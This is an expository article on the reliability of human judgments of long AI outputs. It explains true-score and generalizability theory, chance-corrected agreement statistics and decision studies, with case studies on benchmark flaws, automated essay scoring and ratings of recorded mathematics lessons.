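# The reliability of human judgments of long-horizon AI outputs

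## Why long outputs are hard to judge, and what reliability means

The reliability of human judgments is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. The rest comes from who did the rating, on what day, and which pages they read. Reliability has become a practical problem because AI systems now write research reports, change large programs and prepare professional documents that have no answer key. People judge this work, and developers use their judgments to compare AI systems and train new ones. Competent people often disagree. Developers can easily deal with disagreement about short answers by asking more people, but when a report takes an hour to read, each additional opinion takes another hour.

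### Long outputs and the people who rate them

A long-horizon output is a piece of AI work, such as a research report or a code change, that would take a skilled person hours or days to produce and is slow to check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing measurement by the AI testing organisation METR, also defines a task's length by how long a human expert needs, however fast the AI finishes. METR adds that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. This dependence between parts also makes the result hard to judge. If ten readers each take one chapter of a report, none of them knows whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

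METR's own tasks have success criteria that a program can check, but agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work holistically instead. Work can therefore pass the automatic check without being done well, and judging how well it was done still requires a rater.

A rater, the person who judges an output, may give it a single score, fill in a rubric (a list of criteria, each with its own mark), accept or reject it, rank several outputs, or state a preference between two. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate free-form text. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (graded steps such as "disagree" to "agree") in 22% each, numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and rankings in 3%. Most of the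 texts in that literature, such as dialogues and summaries, are far shorter than a long-horizon output.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) shows how much longer the new material is. It describes a shared test for methods of evaluating AI text, in which the research reports have a median length of about 9,610 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 7,000 English words. To save money, the organisers gave annotators retrieved evidence and preliminary scores for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, and the annotators changed the scores where they thought it necessary. This is sensible, but two raters who start from the same score will probably agree more than two who score from scratch. In other evaluations, practitioners need about an hour to compare two professional deliverables.

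Raters also skim, even when a text is only a little over a hundred words long. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on screen so that 300 online workers had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs of AI responses. The preferred responses averaged about 140 words and the others about 130. The workers rarely skipped the opening of a response but skipped more as it went on, and they skipped more of the response they later rejected. Any two raters also tended to dwell on different words. Of the words that at least one of them dwelt on, both dwelt on only about one in seven.

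Skimming did not by itself produce disagreement in that experiment, since raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had covered 57%. But raters who stop before the last paragraph will miss any error in it, even if they agree with each other. The mouse interface slowed people down, and its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a text fifty times as long, though people are unlikely to read the longer text more completely.

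Judgments also depend on what raters value. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of scoring AI answers. They used their own rules of thumb, gave different reasons even when their scores were unanimous, and rewarded dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. Checking a reference takes several minutes, far longer than counting it. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of user votes on AI systems that search the web, citations that supported their claims raised an answer's appeal only slightly more than irrelevant ones did (regression coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, however, clearly preferred citations that matched the claims.

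More ratings per output would average out some of these differences, but many outputs get only one. The dataset de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs from had one annotator per item. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, but could not because each conversation had only one rater. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train models on human preferences, started from a dataset with four annotations per comparison and kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method for such training). With a single rating, it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the output and how much from the rater. Research papers do somewhat better. Mei and colleagues found a median of three annotators per paper among those that state a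 number, though only about half of the papers with more than one annotator report how much the annotators agreed.

### Agreeing and being right

Validity is whether a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability from validity by the type of error that affects each. Random error lowers reliability by making repeated measurements inconsistent. Systematic error pushes all the measurements in the same direction, which reduces validity. No agreement statistic detects systematic error, because it leaves the measurements consistent with each other.

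SWE-bench Verified is an example of this with expert raters. It is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and a program marks an AI's code change by running tests on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers labelled each problem separately, and OpenAI kept a problem only if none of them reported a severe fault.

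OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 59.4% of them. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because these were the problems most likely to be faulty, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation and rejected correct alternatives. Such a test can look reasonable when read, and the fault may become apparent only when someone submits a correct solution of a different design. In some of the 82 problems, all three raters may have happened to miss a fault that a fourth or fifth would have caught, but adding raters would not have helped with faults that nobody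 can see by reading.

### The true-score model

Classical test theory, which goes back to work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, writes every observed rating as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the rating. T, the true score, is the average rating the output would receive if the measurement could be repeated endlessly, with new raters of the same kind each time. E, the error, is the difference between X and T. The name "true score" is misleading because T includes any bias the raters share. If all raters of a certain kind overvalue footnotes, that overvaluation is part of T, so their ratings can be reliable but invalid.

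Errors defined in this way average zero at every level of T, so they are uncorrelated with T and the variances add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is then

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Suppose that people rate a batch of reports out of ten, and that the true scores have a variance of 1 and the rating errors a variance of 1.5. The reliability of one rating is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40, and a single rating typically misses the true score by about 1.2 points (the square root of 1.5). If the same raters then judge a batch from one strong system, the true scores might be only half as spread out, with a variance of 0.25. Reliability would fall to 0.25/(0.25 + 1.5), or about 0.14, even if the raters' errors were no larger than before. Reliability therefore depends on both the raters and the outputs, though papers sometimes report it as a property of the annotators alone.

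The model combines all error into a single term, E. Generalizability theory divides this term into variance components, one for each source of error.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is also the easiest to misread, partly because raters can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two raters. It is defined as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

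Correcting for chance agreement can drastically lower a reliability score. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On 568 criticisms by human reviewers, two experts agreed 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83%, roughly what two raters would reach if each independently called 90% of criticisms correct. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and puts it at about 20% here, was 0.81 on the same verdicts.

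It is disputed whether to believe the raw agreement rate or the kappa. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar case, in which an AI judge matched the human verdict 83.3% of the time with a kappa of 0.211, and attributes the low kappa to the dominance of one label rather than to real disagreement. That may be right, but when nearly everything gets the same label, the data contain little evidence that the raters can recognise the exceptions, which are usually what they were hired to find.

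Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. The raters in the mouse-tracking experiment reached an alpha of 0.25. For a choice between two responses that win about equally often, this corresponds to agreement on 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin flips.

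Ties distort percentage agreement in another way. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. When a pool of two splits, it has no majority, so the analyst needs a rule for assigning a verdict, and Jha tried several. The experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons when split verdicts counted as ties, and on 29.8% under a rule that favoured the first answer. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pool was unanimous, so that no rule was needed, the figure was 9.2%. Jha treats this as a lower bound because unanimous comparisons are easier.

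Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. Two raters who each have a 90% chance of picking the better of two outputs will agree 82% of the time. If the outputs are so close that the chance is only 60%, they will agree 52% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are also more common when the preference margin is small, and that counting ties instead of discarding them shrinks the estimated margin further. But Jha found that the crowd and expert majorities differed about as often for closely matched models (48%) as for widely separated ones (51%). The gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular answers, so it may be too coarse to show the effect.

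For numeric scores, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the ratio var(T)/var(X) directly by comparing the spread between outputs with the spread among raters of the same output. Although the true ratio cannot be negative, the estimate can be if raters of the same output differ more than the differences between outputs would lead one to expect. The estimate was negative in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where experts rated the overall quality of AI-written research plans. The paper's possible explanations include a poor rating form, too little rater training, real ambiguity in the plans, and plans too similar in quality to tell apart, but the ICC alone cannot distinguish between them.

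### Averaging raters, and correlating with noisy ratings

If k raters judge the same output and their errors are independent, averaging leaves var(T) as it was and divides var(E) by k. Writing r for the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses for mental-health safety. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the ICC for one rater was 0.087. For the average of three, the formula predicts 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087) = 0.222, and the study reports 0.223, a difference due to rounding. Tripling the number of raters moved the ratings from nearly useless to poor. The formula assumes that the added raters resemble the first ones and err independently of them.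 Averaging does not reduce an error that all the raters share.

Unreliable ratings also spoil whatever anyone compares with them. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the damage:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose an automated judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, has a reliability of 0.90, and the human ratings used to check it have a reliability of 0.40. Even if the judge's true scores correlated perfectly with the human true scores, the observed correlation would be √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. A mediocre judge checked against flawless ratings could produce the same result. If both reliabilities are known and the errors of the two measures are unrelated, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation.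 This estimate describes only how well the judge tracks the raters' true scores. If people and the judge both overrate long answers, that preference is part of both true scores and raises the corrected correlation.

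## Generalizability theory: splitting the variance of ratings

Generalizability theory separately estimates the error from harsh raters, tired raters and an unlucky choice of pages, which a single error term would combine. It uses these estimates to predict how reliable a different set of ratings would be, so anyone planning a set of ratings can estimate how much of the error more raters would remove.

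The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced the theory in a 1963 article. In 1972, with Harinder Nanda, they published the full account as a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date the theory from the book, although the four did the research mainly in the 1960s.

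Generalizability theory treats any rating as one of many that would have served as well. A company that has one engineer review a code change on Tuesday would have accepted a review by another qualified engineer on Thursday. The average over all the ratings the company would accept is the output's universe score, which replaces the true score. In the words of the 1972 book, quoted at length in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), "the question of 'reliability' thus resolves into a question of accuracy of generalization". Scores can generalize well to other days and badly to other raters, so one set of ratings can have several reliabilities.

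Shavelson and Webb give an example from psychiatry that shows why the separate estimates are useful. Two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored every interview for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer was almost as large, at 1.82, because the two interviewers drew different information from the same person. The interaction between survivor and rater was only 0.27. With one interviewer and one rater, the reliability was 0.33. The published components imply that adding a second rater would raise it to 0.40 and adding a second interviewer instead would raise it to 0.48, a difference that could not be seen from a single error term.

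### The model for outputs and raters

Suppose that every rater scores every output once. The score that rater r gives to output o is

X_or = μ + ν_o + ν_r + ν_or,e

Here μ is the average of all scores, and ν_o is the amount by which this output's universe score lies above or below it. The rater's leniency is ν_r. The last term holds everything else, which means both the rater's particular liking or dislike of this output and the noise (e) that would change if the same person read it again. The four terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

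σ²(X) = σ²(o) + σ²(r) + σ²(or,e)

The three terms on the right are the variance components, and a study that estimates them is a generalizability study, or G-study. The object of measurement is whatever the ratings are meant to tell apart, in this case the outputs. A facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different, and the only facet here is the rater.

An output is also one AI system's answer to one task. If several systems attempt the same tasks, the term for outputs splits into a part for the system (a), a part for the task (t) and a part for their combination, and the rater terms split in the same way:

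X_atr = μ + ν_a + ν_t + ν_r + ν_at + ν_ar + ν_tr + ν_atr,e

For research reports, the components have the following meanings. The last two rows add the occasion and the section read.

| Component | What produces it |
|---|---|
| System | One system writes better reports than another on most tasks |
| Task | Some questions lead every system to a weak report |
| System by task | One system happens to find the decisive source for this question |
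| Rater | Some raters give high scores to everything |
| System by rater | A rater enjoys one system's style in all its reports |
| Task by rater | A specialist is stricter with every report in her own field |
| System by task by rater | A rater likes this one report more than other raters do |
| Occasion | The same rater gives the same report a different score next week |
| Section read | Two raters read different chapters, and the chapters differ in quality |

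The number of variance components grows quickly as facets are added. Crossing systems, tasks, raters and occasions gives 15, and nobody is likely to estimate that many from readings that take an hour each. Most studies therefore vary one or two facets and either leave the others mixed into the error term or hold them constant, which hides their effects.

If two raters read different thirds of a report, part of their disagreement comes from differences in quality between the thirds. Assigning every rater the same third removes that source of disagreement, but the scores then apply only to that third, and the agreement statistics do not show this limitation.

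### Two coefficients and a worked example

Suppose single ratings have a variance of 1.00, with 0.30 from outputs, 0.10 from rater leniency and 0.60 from everything else. A decision study, or D-study, uses these components to calculate the reliability of a planned design. If n raters all score every output, averaging their ratings divides both the 0.10 and the 0.60 by n.

The right coefficient depends on the decision. Someone choosing the best of ten reports needs only their order. A lenient rater raises all ten scores equally and leaves the order alone, so leniency does not count as error. This gives the generalizability coefficient:

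σ²(o) / (σ²(o) + σ²(or,e)/n)

Someone who accepts every report that scores above 7 needs the level of the score to be right, and a lenient panel will let weak reports through. The dependability coefficient therefore counts leniency as error:

σ²(o) / (σ²(o) + (σ²(r) + σ²(or,e))/n)

| Raters per output | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 | 0.30/1.00 = 0.30 |
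| 3 | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 0.30/0.533 = 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.30/0.375 = 0.80 | 0.30/0.3875 = 0.77 |

With only one facet, the middle column is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to a single-rater reliability of 0.33. The two coefficients are close because the leniency variance is small. If it were also 0.60, three raters would still give a generalizability coefficient of 0.60, but the dependability coefficient would be 0.43.

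Authors use the names of coefficients differently, so published coefficients need checking against their formulas. The Stanford AIMS Lab, for instance, uses "generalizability coefficient" both for a ratio that counts differences in item difficulty as error and for one that doesn't.

### A second reading or a second rater

The 0.60 in the example combines two sources of variance that need different remedies. Suppose 0.35 is stable taste, the rater-by-output interaction, which would remain if the same person read the report again. The other 0.25 is re-reading noise, which comes from lapses of attention, mood and which paragraphs the rater happens to remember.

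A second reading by the same rater halves the noise and leaves the taste untouched:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.25/2) = 0.39

A second rater halves both:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.50

Both options require one more reading. Even if the first rater read every report a hundred times, the coefficient could not rise above 0.30/0.65, or 0.46, which is lower than the coefficient for two people who each read every report once.

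A rater's self-consistency is therefore a poor guide to how well her scores match other raters' scores. In this example, her scores from two separate readings would correlate at (0.30 + 0.35)/0.90 = 0.72, while the scores of two different raters would correlate at 0.33. In practice, the first correlation could come out even higher because people remember their earlier scores.

For automated judges, the difference can be much larger. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to score conversations about emotional support. Running the same judge twice produced noise of 0.095, compared with 1.439 between different judges, so rerunning one judge would have removed almost none of the disagreement. People's ratings of long documents probably vary more than that from one reading to the next, but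 few studies of AI outputs ask anyone to read the same output twice, so the size of this variation is mostly unknown.

### Crossed and nested designs

The calculations so far assume a crossed design, in which the same raters score every output. Rating platforms often use a nested design instead, in which each output has its own set of raters. Harsh raters may then score one report and generous raters another. Differences in leniency no longer cancel out in comparisons between reports, so they count as error even for ranking. In the example, with three raters per report, the coefficient for ranking would be 0.56 instead of 0.60, and the two coefficients would be equal.

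Nesting raters within tasks has the opposite effect. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, works through a writing test in which students answer three prompts and each answer gets two ratings. If the same two raters score everything, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the dependability coefficient is 0.68. With a new pair of raters for each prompt, the coefficients rise to 0.76 and 0.71. Each student still receives six ratings, but from six people instead of two, so individual tastes average out better. All students' answers to a given prompt still go to the same pair, so the comparison between students stays fair.

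The same arrangement works for comparing AI systems. Different raters can score different tasks, as long as each rater scores every system's output on the tasks they are assigned.

### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the raters or tasks in the study stand for a larger set, and fixed if the conclusions apply only to the ones used. Few studies draw their raters at random. Shavelson and Webb suggest a looser test than random sampling, based on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A facet can count as random if the investigator would have been equally content with other raters or tasks of the same kind.

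This choice can change a coefficient more than any improvement to the ratings. When NCME treats the three writing prompts as fixed, the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 for the same scores, because a student's particular success with these three prompts now counts as part of what the test measures rather than as error.

The same thing happens if the single rater in the worked example is treated as fixed. Her taste then counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient for one reading rises from 0.33 to 0.72. The higher figure would be reasonable if she were the only customer for the reports, but misleading if she stood in for thousands of users. Companies that train AI systems on the ratings of a small permanent panel are somewhere in between, and they seldom say which universe of raters they want to generalize to.

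### Estimating the components

The older method of estimation uses mean squares from an analysis of variance. Suppose that four raters score 20 reports in a crossed design. The mean square for reports is four times the variance of the 20 report averages, and the mean square for raters is 20 times the variance of the four rater averages. The residual mean square measures what is left after subtracting both sets of averages. If the components are those of the worked example, the expected values are

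reports: 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 = 1.80

raters: 0.60 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.60

residual: 0.60

An analyst would estimate the variance components from these mean squares. The report component is (1.80 − 0.60)/4 = 0.30, and the rater component is (2.60 − 0.60)/20 = 0.10.

Mixed models can also estimate these variance components. They treat reports and raters as random effects and find the variances that make the observed scores most probable. The usual version, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), is available in standard software such as the lmer function in R. When every rater has scored every output, REML normally gives the same estimates as mean squares. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which had seven language models score the same set of calls, used mean squares because the two methods agree in its balanced design. On average, differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variance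 in a model's score, though the figure for sentiment was 74%.

Ratings of long outputs are rarely complete, because raters drop out or rate different numbers of reports. The sums of squares then no longer add up neatly, and the analyst has to choose between several adjustments. Mixed models handle incomplete data more easily.

Neither method can make up for a small study. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel". They review simulations of two-facet designs in which the estimated variance of the object of measurement had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations. Stable estimates of the facets' own variances required at least eight conditions of each facet, such as eight raters. If each report takes an hour to read, 800 observations take 800 hours. Small studies also produce negative estimates, which analysts usually replace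 with zero, so a reported component of 0.00 may mean only that the study was too small to measure it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in real use, then planning the main study from its results. For an automated judge, this includes changing the wording of the prompt and repeating runs, which takes only computing time, but with human raters even the pilot is expensive.

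### What single ratings cannot separate

If each report gets one rating, from a person who rates nothing else, the data give only the total variance, which is 1.00 in the example. We cannot determine from these scores whether the components are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, which would mean the ratings are mostly noise, or 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which would mean they are excellent.

If each rater scores a batch of reports and the batches are assigned at random, differences between the raters' averages reveal leniency, but quality and individual taste still cannot be separated. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, took the scores that teaching practitioners gave to benchmark items and fitted a model whose only term was for raters. Rater severity accounted for 27–33% of the variance, and the rest was item quality and error together. The paper takes this as evidence that the practitioners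 recognised a shared quality, but the split would look the same if, apart from severity, their scores were pure noise.

Two raters per output are enough to separate quality from the other sources of variance. Separating taste from re-reading noise requires at least some raters to score the same output twice. For the same reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, ran every judge three times on each item.

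A design in which one rater scores everything has a different fault, which *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls "the problem of one". When a facet has only one condition, its effects merge with those of the object of measurement, which almost always makes the error look too small and the coefficient too high. If the rater in the worked example scores all the reports twice, analyzing her scores gives a coefficient of 0.65/(0.65 + 0.125), or 0.84, for the average of two readings, but the coefficient for generalizing to other raters is 0.39.

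Repeating the single-rater study would not correct the estimate. A hundred such studies, each with a different rater, would all give about 0.84, because each estimate includes the rater's taste as part of quality. Brennan makes the same point about essay tests whose publishers cite many high correlations, each from a single prompt. He proposes a smaller additional study with at least two conditions of the missing facet. For example, a developer with one rater and 500 reports could have a second person score 50 of them.

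Automated judges are especially prone to this problem because developers often use only one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a common coefficient of internal consistency, computed from one judge's yes-or-no marks on many responses. A high value may mean that the judge is careful, or only that the test set is filled with very good and very bad responses. Marks from one judge with one prompt are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

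### Outputs or systems

Ratings can help a client decide whether a report is good, or help a developer decide whether one system writes better reports than another. Any facet can become the object of measurement, a principle that Shavelson and Webb attribute to Jean Cardinet and his colleagues, who called it symmetry. But the same ratings can produce very different coefficients for different objects.

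Suppose the 0.30 for outputs consists of 0.05 for systems, 0.10 for tasks and 0.15 for the interaction between them. Of the remaining 0.60, suppose 0.03 comes from raters' liking for particular systems and 0.57 is specific to one report or one reading. Each system writes one report on each of the same 100 tasks, and each report gets one rating.

If ten raters take ten tasks each and score every system's report on those tasks, the coefficient for systems is

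0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15/100 + 0.03/10 + 0.57/100) = 0.83

The coefficient for any one report is still only 0.33, but averaging over 100 reports removes most of the noise in the ratings, so the developer can rank the systems with some confidence.

If one rater scores all 100 tasks, the coefficient is only 0.57, because her preference for certain systems does not average out across tasks. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, it would rise only to 0.63. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives this ceiling for AI judges and concludes that adding items does not reduce the variance from the interaction between system and judge. Exceeding the ceiling requires more judges, although the usual response to noisy results is to run a larger benchmark. The ceiling depends on this interaction variance, which is small in the example and hard to estimate, since estimating it requires several raters who each score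 many outputs from every system.

### A narrow range of quality

Under the true-score model, reliability falls when outputs become more alike, and a D-study shows how many more raters are needed to compensate. Suppose the raters in the worked example move on to a batch whose universe scores have half the standard deviation. The variance for outputs drops from 0.30 to 0.075, and the generalizability coefficient drops from 0.33 to 0.11 with one rater and from 0.80 to 0.50 with eight. Reaching 0.80 would take 32 raters.

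A low coefficient can mean that the outputs are close in quality or that the raters are missing differences that matter. The variance components can help distinguish these cases. If the variance for outputs has fallen and the error variance matches that of earlier studies, the outputs have probably become more alike, at least in the qualities these raters notice.

The error in points does not depend on the range. With three raters, the relative error variance is 0.60/3 = 0.20 in both batches. *Ask Which, Not How Good* recommends reporting the smallest difference that a design can detect, which is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For two reports scored by the same three raters, this is 1.24 points. A reader can see from this figure that a gap of half a point means little, whatever other reports were in the batch.

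Conversely, the overall coefficient can be high because the set includes very weak systems. Stanford AIMS Lab describes benchmarks that separate models well overall but cannot rank the best ones, which get nearly every item right. The overall coefficient does not show this, even though people usually want to compare the best models.

### Essays scored by people and by AI

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the whole procedure to student writing on tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies, with 15 minutes for each. Two trained human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The object of measurement was the student, and the facets were the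 task and the rater.

In the G-study, the AI models differed less in leniency than the two people did. On the stories, the variance of leniency was 0.036 for the models and 0.091 for the people. But the models disagreed much more about which students were better. On the emails, the component that combines student, task and rater was 0.396 for the models and 0.088 for the people. Comparing only the raters' average scores would have made the models look more consistent than the people.

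In the D-study, two tasks of each type and two raters gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters. With one human rater, a test would need four tasks of each type to reach 0.80. Both human designs involve eight readings per student, but the two-rater design needs half as many essays. Adding a third rater improved reliability little, because much of the remaining error came from students doing better on some tasks than others.

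The usual measure of agreement, the correlation between two raters of the same essay, treats the task as fixed and so leaves out variation between tasks. In this study, the correlation for human raters was 0.85 on emails and 0.75 on stories. When the coefficient has to generalize to other tasks of the same type, it falls to 0.54 for emails and 0.57 for stories, so emails are no longer the more reliable task. The raters agreed well about each email, but a student's success with one email was a poor guide to success with the next. A single research report is likely to be just as weak a guide to the system that wrote it, even if all its raters agree.

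Adding raters sometimes made the scores less reliable. For emails, one human and two AI raters gave a lower coefficient than one human and one AI rater. All raters had equal weight, so adding the second AI rater raised the AI share of the score from half to two thirds, and the AI scores were less reliable than the human scores.

These figures are rough because they come from only thirty students and two human raters, far fewer than the simulations recommend. The AI models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.71 is not a comparison with current systems. The task's effect on the coefficient depends much less on which models took part.

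### Dependability that varies across conditions

Using a single coefficient for a whole set of ratings assumes that all outputs are equally hard to score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) tested this assumption on an English exam for foreign learners. The raters were 24 automated scoring programs, each combining one of six ways of representing a text with one of four ways of turning that representation into a score. They scored two essays by each of 300 candidates.

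The programs disagreed about particular essays, but differences in their leniency accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. The dependability coefficient for candidates was 0.76 with all 24 programs scoring both essays, but would be only 0.43 with one program scoring both. An organisation that will use a single scorer therefore cannot rely on a high coefficient from a panel.

Gui then divided the essays into three groups by how unpredictable their word choice was. Dependability fell from 0.88 in the most predictable group to 0.87 and 0.84 in the others. These values are higher than 0.76 because the object of measurement is now the essay, not the candidate, so a candidate's uneven performance no longer counts as error. Even this small decline raised the number of programs needed to reach 0.80 from 12 in the first two groups to 16 in the third. The average difference from the examiners'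 marks was almost identical in all three groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have detected the decline.

The evidence for the decline is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the decline between the first and last groups ran from 0.002 to 0.080, and when the groups were formed from word choice alone, the interval included zero. Longer essays tend to have less predictable wording, and length accounted for part of the decline.

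A larger difference appeared when Gui used programs trained on exams from 2000 to score 78 candidates from 2001. The generalizability coefficient was practically unchanged, at 0.77. The dependability coefficient fell from 0.76 to 0.53, because the programs' scores had shifted by an average of 1.64 points on a scale of 0 to 15, some by much more than others. The programs still ranked the candidates about as consistently as before, but a pass mark set on the 2000 exams would have been unsafe to use in 2001. It is not known whether human raters of long AI outputs drift in the same way. Finding out would require the same people to score comparable material at different times.

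## Recorded school lessons: a full variance study of long material

This first case uses lessons taught by people, not AI output, but it suits generalizability theory better than most evaluations of AI work do. A lesson lasts about an hour, and its transcript runs to thousands of sentences. At least two trained experts scored each of well over a thousand lessons, which is enough to estimate most of the variance components. Researchers also trained AI models on the scores, so the case shows what a model can learn from unreliable labels.

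### Sixty-three raters and 13 items

The recordings come from the Main Study of the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE), which filmed fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four US school districts over three years. Raters scored the videos using a rubric named Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI). For every seven and a half minutes of a lesson, they gave a score from 1 to 3 on each of the rubric's 13 items, such as whether the teacher explains why a procedure works.

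The 63 MQI raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. Few raters of AI outputs get this much training. A separate group of 19 raters scored general classroom quality on a second rubric, with only one rater per lesson, so the rater's influence on those scores cannot be estimated.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, used the MQI scores for a G-study. The NCTE project had already published one, but it covered a different group of eight teachers and nine raters. Hardy's covers 317 teachers, with an average of 5.3 lessons each, and all 63 raters. For each rubric item, the model is

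X_lr = μ + ν_teacher + ν_lesson:teacher + ν_rater + ν_teacher×rater + residual

X_lr is the score that rater r gives to lesson l. The colon means that lessons are nested in teachers, since no two teachers give the same lesson. The residual combines a rater's reaction to a particular lesson with noise. For the D-study, Hardy uses a longer version of the model that adds segments nested in lessons.

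### Teachers or lessons

The object of measurement is the teacher, so if a teacher explains fractions well on Monday and decimals badly on Thursday, the difference counts as error, even if every rater agrees about both lessons. This is the main reason the coefficients are so low. The generalizability coefficient for one human rating is 0.114 over all items, and between 0.09 and 0.15 on the four items that Hardy examines most closely.

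Hardy also reports each component's share of the variance. The last column of the table shows what the coefficient would be if the lesson were the object of measurement instead, calculated by moving the lesson's share from the error to the signal.

| Rubric item | Teacher | Lesson | Rater | Teacher by rater | Residual | Coefficient for teachers | Coefficient for lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
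| Teacher's explanations | 11.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Imprecise language | 8.0% | 29.0% | 14.9% | 3.6% | 44.5% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Response to students' errors | 11.2% | 25.3% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 51.1% | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 12.8% | 24.4% | 11.2% | 1.2% | 50.4% | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Several methods for one problem | 12.7% | 51.0% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 28.1% | 0.13 | 0.66 |
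| Developing generalizations | 2.4% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A coefficient of 0.42 for one expert's view of one lesson is modest but usable, and three such experts would reach 0.69. The same scores look nearly worthless for comparing teachers, where the coefficient is 0.114. Because that lower figure is about telling teachers apart, it does not prove that experts cannot judge long material.

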